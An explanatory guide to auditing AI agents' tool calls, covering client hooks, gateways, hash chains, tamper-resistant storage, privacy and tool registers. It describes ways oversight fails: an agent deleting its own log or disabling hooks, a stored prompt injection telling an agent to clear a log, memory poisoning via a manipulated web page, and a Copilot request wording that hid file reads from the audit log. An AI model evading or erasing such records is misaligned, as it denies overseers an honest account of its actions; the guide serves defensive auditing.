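Each line of Elastic's log contains the time, user, machine, client, model, session, tool, MCP server, command or file path, and outcome. It has no separate field for the credential, the approval, the parent call or the fingerprint of the tool's definition. Elastic also chose to leave out file contents, prompts and model responses. An investigator can therefore use the log to find which machines ran an agent that read a private key last week, but it is of little help in finding who approved the read.

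At first the script saved only the user's identity and the original message from Cursor. These records were hard to search because the same fact was in different places for different events. A shell command, for example, could be under `raw.command` or `raw.tool_input.command`. The script now copies the important fields to fixed places and keeps the original message as a backup. Keeping the original also preserved new fields when Cursor added them.

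In the first two months, the script recorded over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. Elastic's title describes these events as tool calls, but the number of calls is probably much lower, because one shell command can trigger a hook before it runs, another afterwards, and a third that fires after any successful tool call. Nearly a fifth of the events came from Cursor's command-line version, which also runs in scripts and automated jobs. The same `hooks.json` covers this version and the editor.

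The hooks have gaps that better scripting won't fix. An employee with administrator rights can remove them. On the Linux machines, Elastic distributes the hooks through its company Cursor account, so they don't reach anyone who logs in with a personal one. Cursor's developers decide which events have hooks, so a new feature may have none at first.

### Logging that is off until somebody turns it on

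Zscaler, a network security company, publishes a tool server that lets agents view and change a customer's security settings. The server can log every call, but only if whoever runs it sets `ZSCALER_MCP_LOG_TOOL_CALLS=true` or starts it with `--log-tool-calls`, according to Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging*. The tools work either way, so a reviewer who tries a few of them at installation may not notice that the log is missing. The office would then find out after an incident, when somebody asks which agent changed a firewall rule.

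With logging on, a successful call leaves two lines. A search for locations named Leeds could produce these:

```
[TOOL CALL] zia_list_locations | args: {name: "Leeds"}
[TOOL OK] zia_list_locations | 210ms | 3 items
```

If the server writes one log line before each call and another after it, the first line should survive a crash partway through and show that an agent tried something. MEGA's server writes a single event once the call is complete, so a crash during the call would probably leave no record.

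Zscaler's log lines don't identify the user, the session or the approval. In the documented examples, nothing links a result's line to its call's line, so if two agents list locations at the same moment, a reader has to guess which result belongs to which call. The server logs only a summary of the result, such as "3 items", and blanks out arguments whose names suggest a password or key. These lines are useful alongside a client's log, but an investigator would struggle to find out who was responsible from them alone.

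An administrator can turn the setting on without restarting the server, but logging begins with the next call, so earlier calls are lost. OpenTelemetry creates a similar problem by making it optional to record a call's arguments. If a dashboard shows only tool names, people may not notice that the arguments are missing until they need to know what the tools did.

The simplest precaution is a test call during the installation review. After enabling a tool, the reviewer makes a harmless call with a recognisable argument, such as an event titled "Log test 12 October", and checks that the argument appears in the log. If it is missing, the log is off or leaves out arguments. The tool register is a good place to record where each tool's log is kept and who turned it on.

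### Which two points to choose

Recording tool calls at two points that fail in different ways is a reasonable compromise, because a single point leaves large gaps and four produce more data than most people will look at.

A single user should record at the agent client and rely on the tool server, or the service behind it, for tools that can send, pay or delete. The client's record covers the shell and local files, which no remote server can. The service's record is outside the agent's control and often already exists as a sent-mail folder or an account history. It can also show actions missing from the client's record, such as the hidden copies in the `postmark-mcp` case. A gateway is another program to maintain, and operating system logs are tedious for non-specialists to read.

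An organisation should usually log tool calls at both the agent client and a gateway. The gateway's log is on a machine that employees can't easily change, and it covers every client that uses the gateway, even those without hooks. The client's log adds shell commands, calls to local servers, and approvals. The two logs can also be compared to find calls that are missing from one of them. A call that appears only in the gateway's log suggests that the client's hooks are missing or broken, while a call to a remote server that appears only in the client's log has bypassed the gateway.

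This comparison works best if both records share a trace identifier. Otherwise someone has to match them by time, tool and arguments, which becomes guesswork when an agent makes the same call five times in a minute.

A gateway would record little, however, in a company where agents mostly write code on laptops and rarely use remote tool servers. On Elastic's machines, agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands, and neither kind of action normally passes through an MCP gateway. Such a company should pair the client's log with the operating system's, and at least keep a list of machines that have an agent installed but send no records. If a vendor hosts the assistant, the office usually can't install hooks and depends on the records the vendor exports. It should find out what these contain before enabling any tools.

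### What a complete call log leaves out

Even a complete record of every call in Priya's office would not include several things that shape an agent's behaviour, because they happen between calls.

When a long session no longer fits into the text that the model can read at once, the client replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. If Priya typed "don't invite anyone from outside the company" at nine o'clock and the summary leaves this out, the agent may invite the supplier at eleven. The call log will show a valid request from the right session, with no sign that the instruction was lost. This failure was common in at least one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, where the summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

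Agents with a memory can carry instructions from one session to another. Shah and Kathrotia describe a web agent that read a manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden in it, and recalled them later on other websites. The later calls have no visible connection to the product page, which may appear weeks earlier in the log under a different session. The log contains the save to memory only if the agent made it by calling a tool, because there is no call to record when the client saves automatically.

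Undoing a step can also be incomplete. A client may restore the files and delete the conversation while the server running the model keeps a working copy of the deleted text. In a test of seven families of openly available models, this leftover text changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases.

Shah and Kathrotia measured how much is missing from call logs by building a system that also records compaction, memory writes, rollbacks and similar steps. They tested it on 120 normal runs and 120 runs with an inserted fault. They detected 16.7% of the faults from a log of tool calls alone, 23.3% from OpenTelemetry's spans, and 98.3% from their full records. Using the spans also led to false alarms in 35% of the normal runs, while the other two methods produced none.

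These percentages depend heavily on the choice of faults. The researchers used six kinds, with 20 runs of each, and most involve the steps their system was built to record. The 16.7% is 20 faults out of 120, the same number as in one kind. The call log would have done better in a test with more ordinary faults, such as a wrong date in an invitation. The result shows that some failures are practically invisible in a list of calls, but not how common such failures are in real use.

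A log limited to MCP's `tools/call` messages also misses documents that the client fetches from a server, because those requests use a different message, `resources/read`. An agent could therefore read a confidential file without the log recording it. A log without prompts, like Elastic's, doesn't record what the agent was asked to do.

Recording the missing steps would take little storage or time. In Shah and Kathrotia's system, the records averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte per thousand, and writing one typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Checking whether a summary has kept the user's instructions takes more computation, because another model has to read it. Getting access to these steps is a larger obstacle, because the system has to wrap code around each of them inside the agent client. An office can do this with a client it builds itself but usually not with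 a commercial one. None of the 13 Cursor events that Elastic records covers compaction or memory.

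## Keeping the log complete, unaltered and private

An office that has chosen what to log and where to record it still has to check that every call reaches the log, prevent changes to the records, and limit who can read them. These aims conflict. A log that holds the full arguments of every call also holds passwords, customer details and reasons for sick leave. If someone asks the office to erase their data, the office has to change records that are supposed to be unalterable. Blanking out names protects people but makes missing calls harder to find, because the best way to find them is to match the log against other records.

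### Numbering the records

The simplest way to check that a log is complete is to number its records. The agent client adds one to a counter before each tool call and writes the number into the call's record. If the central store receives records 58,213 and 58,215 but not 58,214, a record is missing, perhaps because of a crash, a full disk or a deletion.

A gap in the record numbers is visible only between two surviving records. If the last twenty records of a session disappear, the remaining numbers are still consecutive, so the client should end each session with a record that gives the total number of records. A week without calls looks the same as a week in which logging had stopped, unless the client writes an hourly "still recording" entry. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity for whole stages of an agent's work, such as an approval. A stage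 missing from the log may not have happened, or may have happened without being recorded, and the paper suggests that explicit markers at the start and end of each stage may be necessary.

The counter also misses any call that the logging code doesn't cover. *MCP Logs*, a WordPress plugin, records the requests that agents send to a site. It recognises them by a session header, so a request without that header still reaches the site but isn't logged. Most clients send the header today, but that may change as MCP moves to stateless operation.

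### Test calls and the Copilot audit gap

The test call from the installation review shows only that logging worked on that day, so the office should repeat it on a schedule.

*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes how the security company Datadog tested audit logging in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Datadog created an agent, took several actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours for late entries, and searched the audit log. Four kinds of entry were missing, including those for removing an agent's sign-in requirement and for switching off the log of its conversations. Anyone with editing rights could have done both, published the agent, and then questioned it as an anonymous visitor without leaving a record, though Knowles doesn't report that anyone did.

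Datadog reported the fault to Microsoft in September 2025, and by mid-October all four entries appeared. Two of them were missing again in November and still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the fault. A customer who tested only in late October would have seen all four entries and trusted the log.

A more serious gap affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that works with a company's documents and email. When a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log normally records that Copilot read the file for that user. Pistachio reports in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that on 4 July 2025 it found a way to prevent this. If the user asked Copilot not to include a link to the file in its summary, the log did not show that Copilot had read the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential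 files this way.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Pistachio that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It assigned no public vulnerability number because customers had nothing to install, and said it did not plan to inform them.

The evidence that the gap existed is good, because Pistachio's account is first-hand and quotes Microsoft's replies. Pistachio learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports the fix but adds no independent test. Neither does OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a public list of AI incidents that cites Neowin. Nobody has published how many customers' logs are incomplete. The OECD entry mentions no direct harm, but that is weak reassurance because the flaw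 would have hidden the evidence.

Sequence numbers would probably not have revealed the gap, because there was no sign that a record had ever existed. Pistachio found it while trying to trigger log entries for its own product, in effect by making a test call. The fault depended on how the user worded the request, so an office should test awkward cases as well as normal ones. Awkward cases include a call that fails, a call that a person refuses, a call by a sub-agent, and a request that tells the agent not to mention its source.

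### Comparing the log with a bill

The office can find calls that never reached its logging code by comparing its log with a count kept by someone else. Suppose Priya's assistant uses a paid service that looks up company details. The provider bills the office for 10,400 calls in September, but the office's log holds 9,950. The log is missing 450 calls, or 4.3% of those billed.

The bill is useful evidence because the office didn't write it, and a provider that charges per call is unlikely to leave any out. The provider may count too many, though, so there may be a harmless explanation if the bill shows more calls than the log.

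| Likely cause of the missing calls | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The bill and the log use different time zones | Differences on the first and last day of the month |
| The client resent requests after a timeout but logged each call once | Extra billed calls just after slow ones |
| The provider bills several lookups for one call | The same ratio every day |
| Logging failed for a time | One continuous stretch without records |
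| The agent reached the service through its shell | Shell commands that contain the provider's address |
| Another program, or a thief, uses the same token | Calls from an unfamiliar machine or at odd hours |
| Somebody deleted records | Gaps in the sequence numbers |

The dates of the missing calls help narrow down the cause. If 430 of the 450 calls fall on Tuesday 15 September, logging probably failed that day. If the log lacks fifteen calls every night, a scheduled job on another machine is a more likely explanation.

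Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out. Suppose the log includes 150 failed calls that the provider didn't bill. Only 9,800 logged calls then match the bill, so 600 billed calls are missing from the log, not the 450 found by comparing totals. If the provider lists individual calls, the office should match them one by one. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows a distinction from financial auditing. Tracing each log entry to the outside record tests whether the logged events happened, and tracing each outside entry to the log tests whether the log is complete.

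Many tools charge a flat fee or nothing, so there is no per-call bill to compare with the log. A sent-mail folder, a calendar's change history or a gateway's call count can be used instead. Each extra record also stores more personal data, so Zhao advises keeping only the fields that the comparison needs.

### A hash chain in three records

A complete log is poor evidence if somebody can quietly edit it. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the record before it. In symbols, with *r* for a record's content and *h* for its hash:

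*h*ₙ = hash(*r*ₙ together with *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here are three records from Priya's office. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters; real ones commonly have 64.

```
no.  call                           previous   hash
1    create_event  guest: Sam       GENESIS    a41f
2    send_email    to: supplier     a41f       7c09
3    delete_event  id: evt-8790     7c09       e3d2
```

Suppose someone changes the recipient in record 2 from the supplier to Sam. The content now produces a different hash, say 19bb, which doesn't match the stored 7c09. The person can replace the stored hash with 19bb, but record 3 still gives 7c09 as the previous hash. Deleting record 2 or swapping two records also breaks the link.

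Record 3 is unprotected because no record follows it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured this weakness by tampering with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected every reordering but missed one of the ten edits and one of the ten deletions, both at the final record. The 90% detection rate for edits and deletions therefore depends on the positions the researchers chose, and someone who wanted to hide a recent call would target the end of the log.

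Anyone who controls the whole log can change a record, then recalculate its hash and those of all later records, so that the new chain is as consistent as the old one. Bindschaedler and colleagues needed about 48 microseconds to write each chained record, so rebuilding a chain of 10,000 records would take roughly half a second. Cutting records off the end is even easier because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out.

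The remedy is to store the latest hash and the number of records somewhere else. For example, a script in Priya's office could email both to the company's outside accountant every evening. If someone later rewrites Monday's records, the chain will no longer produce the hash that the accountant received on Monday. The accountant sees only the hash and the number of records, not the calls themselves.

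The copy has to be out of reach of the people who run the log. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a second log under the same control still requires trust in its operator. The copy also has to be made often, because if it is emailed only each evening, someone could alter the day's records in the afternoon. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which concerns robots controlled by language models, suggests that a high-risk system store the hash elsewhere after every privileged action.

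Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 records, assuming low network fees. In their test, it also exposed all ten attempts to present a second, internally consistent version of the log, while the hash chain alone caught none. They add that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a blockchain is worthwhile when organisations in a dispute haven't agreed on whom to trust. Priya's office can keep using the accountant instead of a blockchain.

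A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. If the client doesn't log an email, the chain connects the records on either side of it. In Zhao's invented example, a signed, chained log contains three external emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email through a path that wasn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account.

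Zhao also cites a recent experiment on the logs that an agent's software keeps about itself. The experimenters introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into such a log. A hash chain over the log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The experiment is small, but the difference follows from how a hash chain works, since it protects whatever the software wrote, even if that is false or incomplete.

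### Keeping the agent away from its own log

An agent shouldn't be able to change or delete the record of its calls, but some tools make tampering easy. AWS's *Guardrails and tracking usage* describes a tool server for Valkey, an open-source database. The server writes every call, with its parameters and result, to `valkey-mcp-server.log` in the client's working directory, where the agent normally works.

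This is convenient for watching the agent live, which is the use AWS suggests. But the log is weak evidence, because an agent that can edit files or run shell commands in that folder can probably change it. Even an agent that isn't malicious may delete the log if a developer asks it to clear out old files. The agent may also be able to read the log during an unrelated task and see the results of earlier database queries.

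The WordPress plugin *MCP Logs* has stronger safeguards. It gives agents ten tools for working with the site's log but withholds the two that delete records. An outsider could put an instruction to clear the log into a request, which the plugin would store and the administrator's agent would later read while reviewing the log. If the agent had a tool for deleting records and followed the instruction, it would erase the evidence of the attack. Before version 1.1.0, agents had both deletion tools, and visitors without an account could plant log entries by sending requests to invented addresses. Version 1.1.0 fixed both problems. It also refuses clean-up requests with a cut-off date in the last 24 hours, so a scheduled job can't erase the most recent entries.

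Administrators can still delete the whole log through the plugin's API. The plugin's page is written as if a person would do this, but an agent with shell access and an administrator's password could send the same request.

The safest arrangement is to write the log from an account that can add records but can't change or delete them. This is difficult on a laptop, where the agent's commands run under the user's own account. The client should send each record to another machine within seconds, using a credential that only allows additions. Someone who tampers with the laptop can then access only the records it hasn't sent yet. The agent could still switch logging off by editing the settings, such as Cursor's `hooks.json`, so those files need protection too. If the agent did this, the "still recording" entries would stop, which would reveal the change.

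### What protection costs, and what it can't restore

Nian and colleagues argue that an agent system is accountable only if someone can tell from its records what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many calls the log holds. Their three pieces of evidence all come from tools their own group developed, and nobody has yet tested the whole approach on one working system.

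To show how far current software falls short, they report a scan of the source code of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. This suggests careless engineering, but it is only indirect evidence about logs, because the scan looked for security flaws and a project can still log an unsafe tool well.

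The 617 findings in the six projects are also better treated as places to check than as confirmed flaws. When a later version of the same scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it classed 615 of its own 680 findings (90.4%) as likely false alarms. Most of these arose because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design, so the rate may not apply to the six projects.

The program Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against rules, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically needs 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so few users would notice the delay, and it is a poor reason to leave out such protection. The test doesn't show that the records are complete, because Aegis can record only the calls that pass through it. Its rules also wrongly flagged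 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an office making 10,400 harmless calls a month would have about 125 wrongly flagged calls to sort out, though it could keep the logging and relax the rules.

For cases where the log is missing, Nian and colleagues tested a way to identify which agent wrote a text. The method gives each agent's word choices a faint statistical pattern linked to a secret key. In groups of four to six agents, someone with the keys could attribute 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with about 4% for the best alternative tested. This might establish which agent drafted an email, but it can't recover the arguments of a tool call or the name of the person who approved it, and the pattern must already be in place when the agent writes.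 Similarly, signing an old log can't reveal changes that somebody made before the signature.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a simpler design with three layers. In the first, small pieces of code report events from existing software, and people enter their approvals and exceptions with reasons. The second stores everything in one hash chain, where new records can only be added at the end. The third lets an auditor check the chain, filter it and export part of it, and each export can itself be recorded. The design is built around a model's life, from training to deployment, so an office would have to add events for individual tool calls.

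The most useful idea for Priya's office is to record people's decisions in the same hash chain as the agent's calls. If the office manager's approval of the calendar tool and the tool's later calls share one chain, nobody can backdate an approval after an incident without breaking the chain. This works only if the office keeps a copy of the latest hash elsewhere, which Ojewale and colleagues include as an option. Their prototype's check only recalculates the chain, so it would accept a log with its last records missing.

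### Protecting personal data and secrets

Tool calls contain whatever people ask agents to handle. One month of Priya's log might include a customer's bank details, the date of a colleague's operation and a password that somebody pasted into a request. An investigator may later want to know whether the agent emailed Sam's salary to the supplier, and whether the log can show this depends on how the office stored the arguments of each call.

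| Storage method | What the investigator can learn | Remaining privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full storage | The exact text of the email | Anyone who can open the log can read everything |
| Redaction (blanking out chosen values) | That an email went out, but not the blanked-out amount | Secrets that the redaction rules fail to recognise |
| Hashing | Whether the amount equals a figure the investigator already suspects | Others can test guesses too |
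| Short retention | Everything before the deadline, nothing afterwards | Full exposure until the deadline |

Redaction works best for passwords and access tokens, which an investigator almost never needs to read. *MCP Logs* replaces the headers that carry them with "[redacted]" before storing a request. In an earlier version, three entries on its list of headers could never match anything because WordPress writes header names with underscores and the list used hyphens. The settings wouldn't reveal this problem, but sending a test call with a fake password and searching the log for it would. Header rules also don't catch a password in the body of a request.

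Truncation can also leave the log incomplete. By default, the plugin stores at most 64 KB of each request and response, so an investigator can't tell from the log what the rest of a longer one contained.

Logging a hash in place of a private value keeps evidence of the value, but it gives little privacy if people can guess the value. If the log holds the hash of a colleague's email address, anyone with the staff list can hash the 400 addresses and see which one matches. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion possibilities, which an ordinary graphics card can try in seconds. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation, prevents this for anyone without the key. The office then has to keep the key away from the log but available to an investigator.

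Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce the conflict between erasing data and protecting a chain by encrypting the arguments and results, storing them separately, and putting only their hash in the chain. The office can then delete the contents without breaking the chain. Each record has its own key, so an auditor who needs three records out of a thousand can receive only three keys. Deleting a key doesn't permanently erase its record, though, because the office can calculate the key again from a master secret. The researchers also don't claim that destroying keys satisfies data protection law. If the deleted text was short and predictable, somebody could still find it by checking guesses against the hash in the chain, unless the office had added random characters before hashing.

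Short retention is the simplest method and limits the damage if the log leaks, but it fails when people ask questions after the relevant records have been deleted. Sam's manager asked about the supplier four months after the meeting, when a 30-day log would have been useless.

Most offices can combine these methods by redacting passwords immediately, keeping the time, tool, person and approval for a long period, and deleting most arguments and results after perhaps 90 days. Arguments and results from tools that send, pay or delete are worth keeping longer, because most disputes can be settled by checking the arguments. When an incident is discovered, someone has to stop the scheduled deletion for the sessions involved. The law may require a longer minimum retention period.

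### The objection that the log watches employees

A record of what Priya's assistant did also shows when Priya started work, what she asked for, which documents interested her, and how many seconds she spent on an approval. A manager could use it to rank staff by speed or to find out who has been updating a CV. Employees have good reason to object, especially if the office introduced the log as a safety measure for software.

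Companies sometimes use these logs to monitor people deliberately, not just as a side effect of monitoring agents. Pistachio's first example of why audit logs matter is an employee who downloads files before leaving to start a competitor. The log can also protect employees, for example by showing that a nightly job, not the office manager whose token it used, deleted a customer's booking.

Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs shouldn't legitimise the surveillance of workers, and that access to them should be proportionate and open to audit. In practice, the office can tell staff what it records and rule out using the log to assess performance. Routine reviews can replace names with codes, so a reviewer sees that "user 14" made an unusual call but needs a second person's agreement to find out who that is. The system should record each lookup where the reviewer can't delete it. Staff or their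 representatives should be able to inspect these records, because a manager who misuses the log is unlikely to report it.

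## Finding heavily used tools that nobody remembers enabling

A call log shows how often agents use each tool, but not whether anyone still wants the tool or could explain why it is there. The tool register, which names an owner for each tool, is the place to write that down. To find forgotten tools, an office compares the register with the log and then asks people about the tools that don't fit. The work has five steps:

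1. Build the register from client settings, server lists and authorisations.
2. Match it against the log.
3. Sort the tools by whether they have an owner and whether agents use them.
4. Ask the owners to confirm that they still need their tools, and look for owners where there are none.
5. Rank the tools by ownership and by the harm that one call could do.

### Building the tool register

Before Elastic had a log, it knew only about the MCP servers that people remembered to mention. A list made from memory misses forgotten tools, so it is better to start from the settings on people's machines.

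Agent clients keep their lists of tool servers in ordinary files. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the locations of these files for several common clients and describes a program that looks for unapproved agents on Windows computers.

| Agent client | Where it lists its tool servers |
|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | `claude_desktop_config.json` in `%APPDATA%\Claude` |
| Claude Code | `~/.claude.json` |
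| Codex | `~/.codex/config.toml` |
| Cursor | `~/.cursor/mcp.json` |
| VS Code and GitHub Copilot | `mcp.json` files |
| Many clients, for one project only | `.mcp.json` or `.vscode/mcp.json` in the project's folder |

The project files are easy to miss. The version of the program that Canale and Soulis tested reads only the files in the user's profile, so it doesn't find servers set up for a single project. Settings files can also contain passwords and access tokens, so a script that reads these files should copy only each server's name and its address or start command. Canale and Soulis record that a key is present but never its value.

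The settings list servers, but the register needs a row for each tool, because one server may offer both a harmless search and a tool that deletes records. A gateway or agent client that already uses the server has the server's tool list. If neither is available, somebody has to start the server and request the list. A local server runs with the permissions of the person who starts it, so an unfamiliar one should run in a sandbox.

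A hosted assistant may have no settings file on anyone's machine. Its connections appear instead among the authorisations in the accounts it uses, for example on a work email account's connected apps page. These pages are often the best evidence of who enabled a tool, because they usually show whose account granted access and sometimes when. Built-in tools, such as a client's shell, may not appear in settings files or on these pages, so somebody has to record them by hand.

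Here is a row from the register of an invented firm, an insurance broker whose tools will serve as the example below:

```yaml
tool: sync_calendar
server: sync.example.com
enabled_by: tom@example.com     # left the firm in March 2026
enabled_on: 2025-11-05
owner:                          # blank until a current person accepts
purpose: unknown
can_do: read and change staff calendars
expected_use: unknown
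last_confirmed: 2025-11-05
expires: none set
```

The row in the register has separate fields for the person who enabled the tool and the person responsible for it now. A blank owner field is useful because it shows that the tool has no known owner. Filling every blank with "IT" hides this and makes the register look finished, even though nobody in IT may know what the calendar sync is for.

Sometimes no person enabled the tool. Canale and Soulis point out that an agent can install packages and start tool servers by itself, using the permissions of the person who runs it. The register should then name the session in which the agent did this and the person who started that session.

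### Matching the register against the log

The match must use both the server and the tool name. The server's address identifies it more reliably than its label, because one employee may label the calendar server "calendar" and another "gcal".

If both lists are in a database, one query can do the work:

```sql
SELECT COALESCE(r.server, c.server) AS server,
       COALESCE(r.tool, c.tool)     AS tool,
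       r.owner,
       r.last_confirmed,
       COALESCE(c.calls, 0)         AS calls,
       c.people
FROM register r
FULL OUTER JOIN (
  SELECT server, tool,
         COUNT(*)                      AS calls,
         COUNT(DISTINCT started_by_id) AS people
  FROM call_log
  WHERE time_sent >= '2026-09-01' AND time_sent < '2026-10-01'
  GROUP BY server, tool
) c ON r.server = c.server AND r.tool = c.tool
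ORDER BY calls DESC;
```

The query needs `FULL OUTER JOIN` to keep rows that appear in only one of the two lists. An ordinary join would drop every tool that agents never called and every tool missing from the register. For short lists, comparing two sorted columns in a spreadsheet also works.

Each tool then falls into one of five groups.

| Group | Likely explanation | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
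| Owned and used | Normal use | Does the owner still need it? |
| Owned and idle | A finished project, or a job that runs once a year | When does the owner next expect to use it? |
| Unowned and used | Someone left, or several people share it | Who would notice if it stopped? |
| Unowned and idle | An old trial | Does anyone recognise it? |
| Called but absent from the register | A new, renamed or unapproved tool | Who started the sessions that call it? |

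An "idle" tool is one with no logged calls in the chosen period. A busy tool also looks idle if its logging is switched off, so a count of zero is worth checking with a test call.

### Asking owners to confirm

People will mostly answer yes to "Please confirm that your tools are still required," because yes is the quickest reply. It helps to include some facts about the tool and ask for a sentence in reply, for example, "The assistant used the customer-data export 12 times in September, most recently on the 28th. It sends names and addresses to an outside server. What do you use it for, and what would go wrong if it stopped?" The register can then record the answer and its date, or list the tool as unconfirmed if nobody replies.

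Reviewers can use the log to find people to ask about a tool that has no owner. The people who started the sessions that used it may recognize it, and so may the people whose calendars or files it changes. If the tool costs money, the finance department knows who approves the invoice. Sometimes a person needs the tool but doesn't want to be responsible for it, so its owner field stays blank even though the tool is no longer forgotten.

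The number of users affects how easy this is. From its log, Elastic found more than 300 different MCP servers in use, 86% of them used by only one or two people. Confirmation is fairly quick for those roughly 260 servers because there are few people to ask, but one resignation can leave a server with nobody who knows it. The other 40 or so have at least three users each, so the risk is that everyone assumes a colleague is in charge.

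### An invented example with 14 tools

In an invented example, an insurance broker's register lists 13 tools. Its agents made 12,000 tool calls in September, including calls to one tool that isn't on the register.

| Group | Tools | Calls | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned and used | 7 | 7,621 | 63.5% |
| Owned and idle | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Unowned and used | 2 | 4,332 | 36.1% |
| Unowned and idle | 2 | 0 | 0% |
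| Called but absent from the register | 1 | 47 | 0.4% |

Three of the tools deserve a closer look.

The document search tool received 5,100 calls, more than any other tool. It runs during office hours, when people ask the assistant questions, and its owner confirmed it 20 days ago.

The calendar sync made 4,320 calls, or 36% of the total. Tom, who has since left, enabled it 330 days ago. It makes one call every ten minutes, day and night. About 24% of its calls fall within the firm's 40-hour working week, which is roughly what a timer should produce, since 40 hours is 24% of a 168-hour week. If the tool ran only when staff asked for something, that share would be much closer to 100%.

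The customer-data export made only 12 calls, but each one sent customer records to an outside company. The register lists its owner as "Sales". When the office manager asked the three people in sales, one said she needed the export, and all three thought somebody else looked after it.

Here is how the order changes when the office manager stops ranking by frequency and puts unowned tools first, starting with the one whose calls could do the most harm:

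| Tool | Rank by calls | Owner | What one call can do | Rank by ownership and consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | 1 | Named, confirmed 20 days ago | Read internal files | 3 |
| Calendar sync | 2 | None | Change staff calendars | 2 |
| Customer-data export | 3 | "Sales", no named person | Send customer data outside | 1 |

The export and the document search swap places. The change is bigger among all 14 tools, where the export ranks tenth by number of calls, last among those that agents used. Someone who reviewed only the five most-called tools would miss it. The export is also the quickest of the three to check, since a person can read all 12 of its calls in full.

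The calendar sync is second in both rankings. Its high call count suggests that the firm depends on it, so a reviewer reading the list sorted by calls would probably look no further into it. It ranks second in the other list because it can change everyone's calendar and nobody is responsible for it.

This ranking puts ownership before consequence. A firm with a payments tool might well rank by consequence first, so that an owned tool that moves money comes ahead of an unowned unit converter. Both rules give the same order for these three tools.

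It is useful to add to each row the number of calls since someone last confirmed the tool. Nobody has confirmed the calendar sync since Tom enabled it, so its count is 144 × 330 = 47,520. This assumes a constant rate, and a log that goes back far enough would give the exact figure. The document search has received about 3,400 calls since its owner confirmed it, even though it is called more often.

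The number measures how much an agent has done based on an old decision. Like any other count, it doesn't account for how much harm one call can do. If someone last confirmed the export 400 days ago, it has been called about 160 times since then and would still rank last of the three. The potential harm per call needs a separate column.

### Why steady use looks normal to a detector

Many monitoring products are designed to detect unusual behaviour automatically by comparing a tool's activity with its own past and raising an alarm when it changes. The more regularly a forgotten tool runs, the less likely they are to flag it. The calendar sync made 144 calls yesterday, 144 the day before and 144 on the same day last month, so it would not trigger an alarm.

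The sync looked unusual only once, on 5 November 2025, when it went from no calls to 144 in a day. A detector would have raised an alarm, but Tom was still there and could say that he had just set it up. With a baseline of the last 30 days, the detector would have treated the sync as normal after 16 days, when it had been running for more than half of that period. Tom's departure in March, the event that mattered, didn't change the number of calls.

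Canale and Soulis make a more general argument about a related problem, telling an AI agent from an ordinary program by its behaviour alone. They describe "behavioural twins", two programs that do exactly the same things on the computer, one connected to an AI service and the other to something else. Any detector that looks only at behaviour must give the same answer for both, however it analyses what it observes. They call this result trivial, and it is, but it also applies to forgotten tools. If two firms have the same calendar sync and identical logs, but only one has an owner for the tool, no analysis of the calls can show which firm has forgotten it.

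Canale and Soulis tested their version with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, running each five times on one workstation. Two rules that used behaviour alone flagged every harmless twin. Their own detector, which also checks what service a program is connected to, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs. They consider the test too small to rank detectors, which seems right. But it does show that the missing fact, which for a forgotten tool is who needs it, has to come from somewhere other than behaviour.

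A trained detector has the same problem. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, IBM Research, 2025) examines thousands of runs from two agent systems, a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant, to find those that went wrong without an error message. A model trained on both good and bad runs was right 98% of the time on the first system and 95% on the second. A model trained only on good runs reached 96% and 90%, and a method without labels reached 85% and 83%.

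The models did well partly because the researchers counted a run as abnormal if the agent used any tool more than once, and gave the models the number of tool calls as an input. Many real tasks require two searches, so this definition would flag normal work. About 62% of the stock-market runs were abnormal, far more than an office should expect. The abnormal runs that the models missed were mostly short and closely resembled normal ones.

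The second model, trained only on good runs, is more practical for an office because labelling bad runs is slow. But if the broker trained it on last month's log, 36% of the examples of normal behaviour would come from the forgotten calendar sync.

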